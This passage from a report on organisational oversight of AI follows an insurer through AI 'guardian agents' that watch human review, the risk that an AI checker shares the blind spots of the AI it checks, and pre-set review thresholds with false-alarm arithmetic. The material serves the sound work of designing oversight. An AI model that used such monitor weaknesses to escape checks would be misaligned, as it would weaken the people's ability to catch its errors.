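The automation manager should not run these tests, because poor results could threaten the automation programme. Mitchell and colleagues recommend more generally that the people who oversee an AI should not benefit from approving its output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into three layers. At the insurer, these could be a supervisor who checks individual claims, an analyst who follows trends and a compliance officer who enforces the rules. They tried out a template for documenting such arrangements in four areas. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that neither of the two people assigned to oversee the system would take responsibility.

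Given the sample sizes, one company's measurements are rarely enough to detect a loop, and companies may not want to publish them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with results combined across an industry. Bollinger and colleagues want independent monitors with steady funding from outside the AI industry. Both arrangements would let someone compare organisations without relying on suppliers' accounts of their own products.

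AI could do the measuring. Mitchell and colleagues discuss "guardian agents", AI systems that would watch for signs that human oversight is getting worse. AI could easily count decisions, compare first and final judgements, and flag reviews that took only seconds. But an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security that reports no new experiment, cites research in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

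Buying the checker from a different supplier is therefore a partial solution. People should still choose the test cases and check a sample of the results by hand. The insurer should also count the checker as one of its uses of AI. Otherwise, the monitoring could add to the growth it is supposed to detect, and the figures would not include it.

### When a measurement should trigger a review

Kulveit and colleagues treat the thresholds beyond which people lose critical influence as an open research question. Some proposals do give numbers. *When Not to Automate* (2026) scores jobs from 0 to 1 on how much trust and goodwill an organisation would lose by automating them. Above 0.70, its protocol has AI assist the employee instead of replacing them. A branch adviser who deals with customers in person scores about 0.90. A fixed rule is harder to argue away, but its result depends on the chosen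 weights and cut-off.

An organisation could instead set thresholds relative to its own starting point and write them down before adoption. For the insurer, they might be:

| Measure | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|
| Matched cases put to the language model | It endorses software at least 10 points more often than clerks |
| Planted errors | Staff catch less than half as many as in the first test |
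| Unaided drills | Accuracy is 10 points below its level before adoption |
| Return to the old method | It would take more than six months |
| AI's part in decisions about AI | The share rises by 20 points in a year without better or cheaper tools |

*Illustrative thresholds.*

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the insurer checked all five measures every quarter, and each check had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 64 per cent. Requiring the same measure to fail twice in a row would reduce that to about 5 per cent, if the errors are independent, but would delay a genuine alarm by three months.

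Whether that delay is safe depends on how long the insurer would need to reverse course. If the remaining clerks plan to leave in four months and training replacements takes eleven, the insurer could lose the people who would do the training while it waits for a second result. In that case, one bad drill should be enough to pause further automation while someone independent reviews the evidence.
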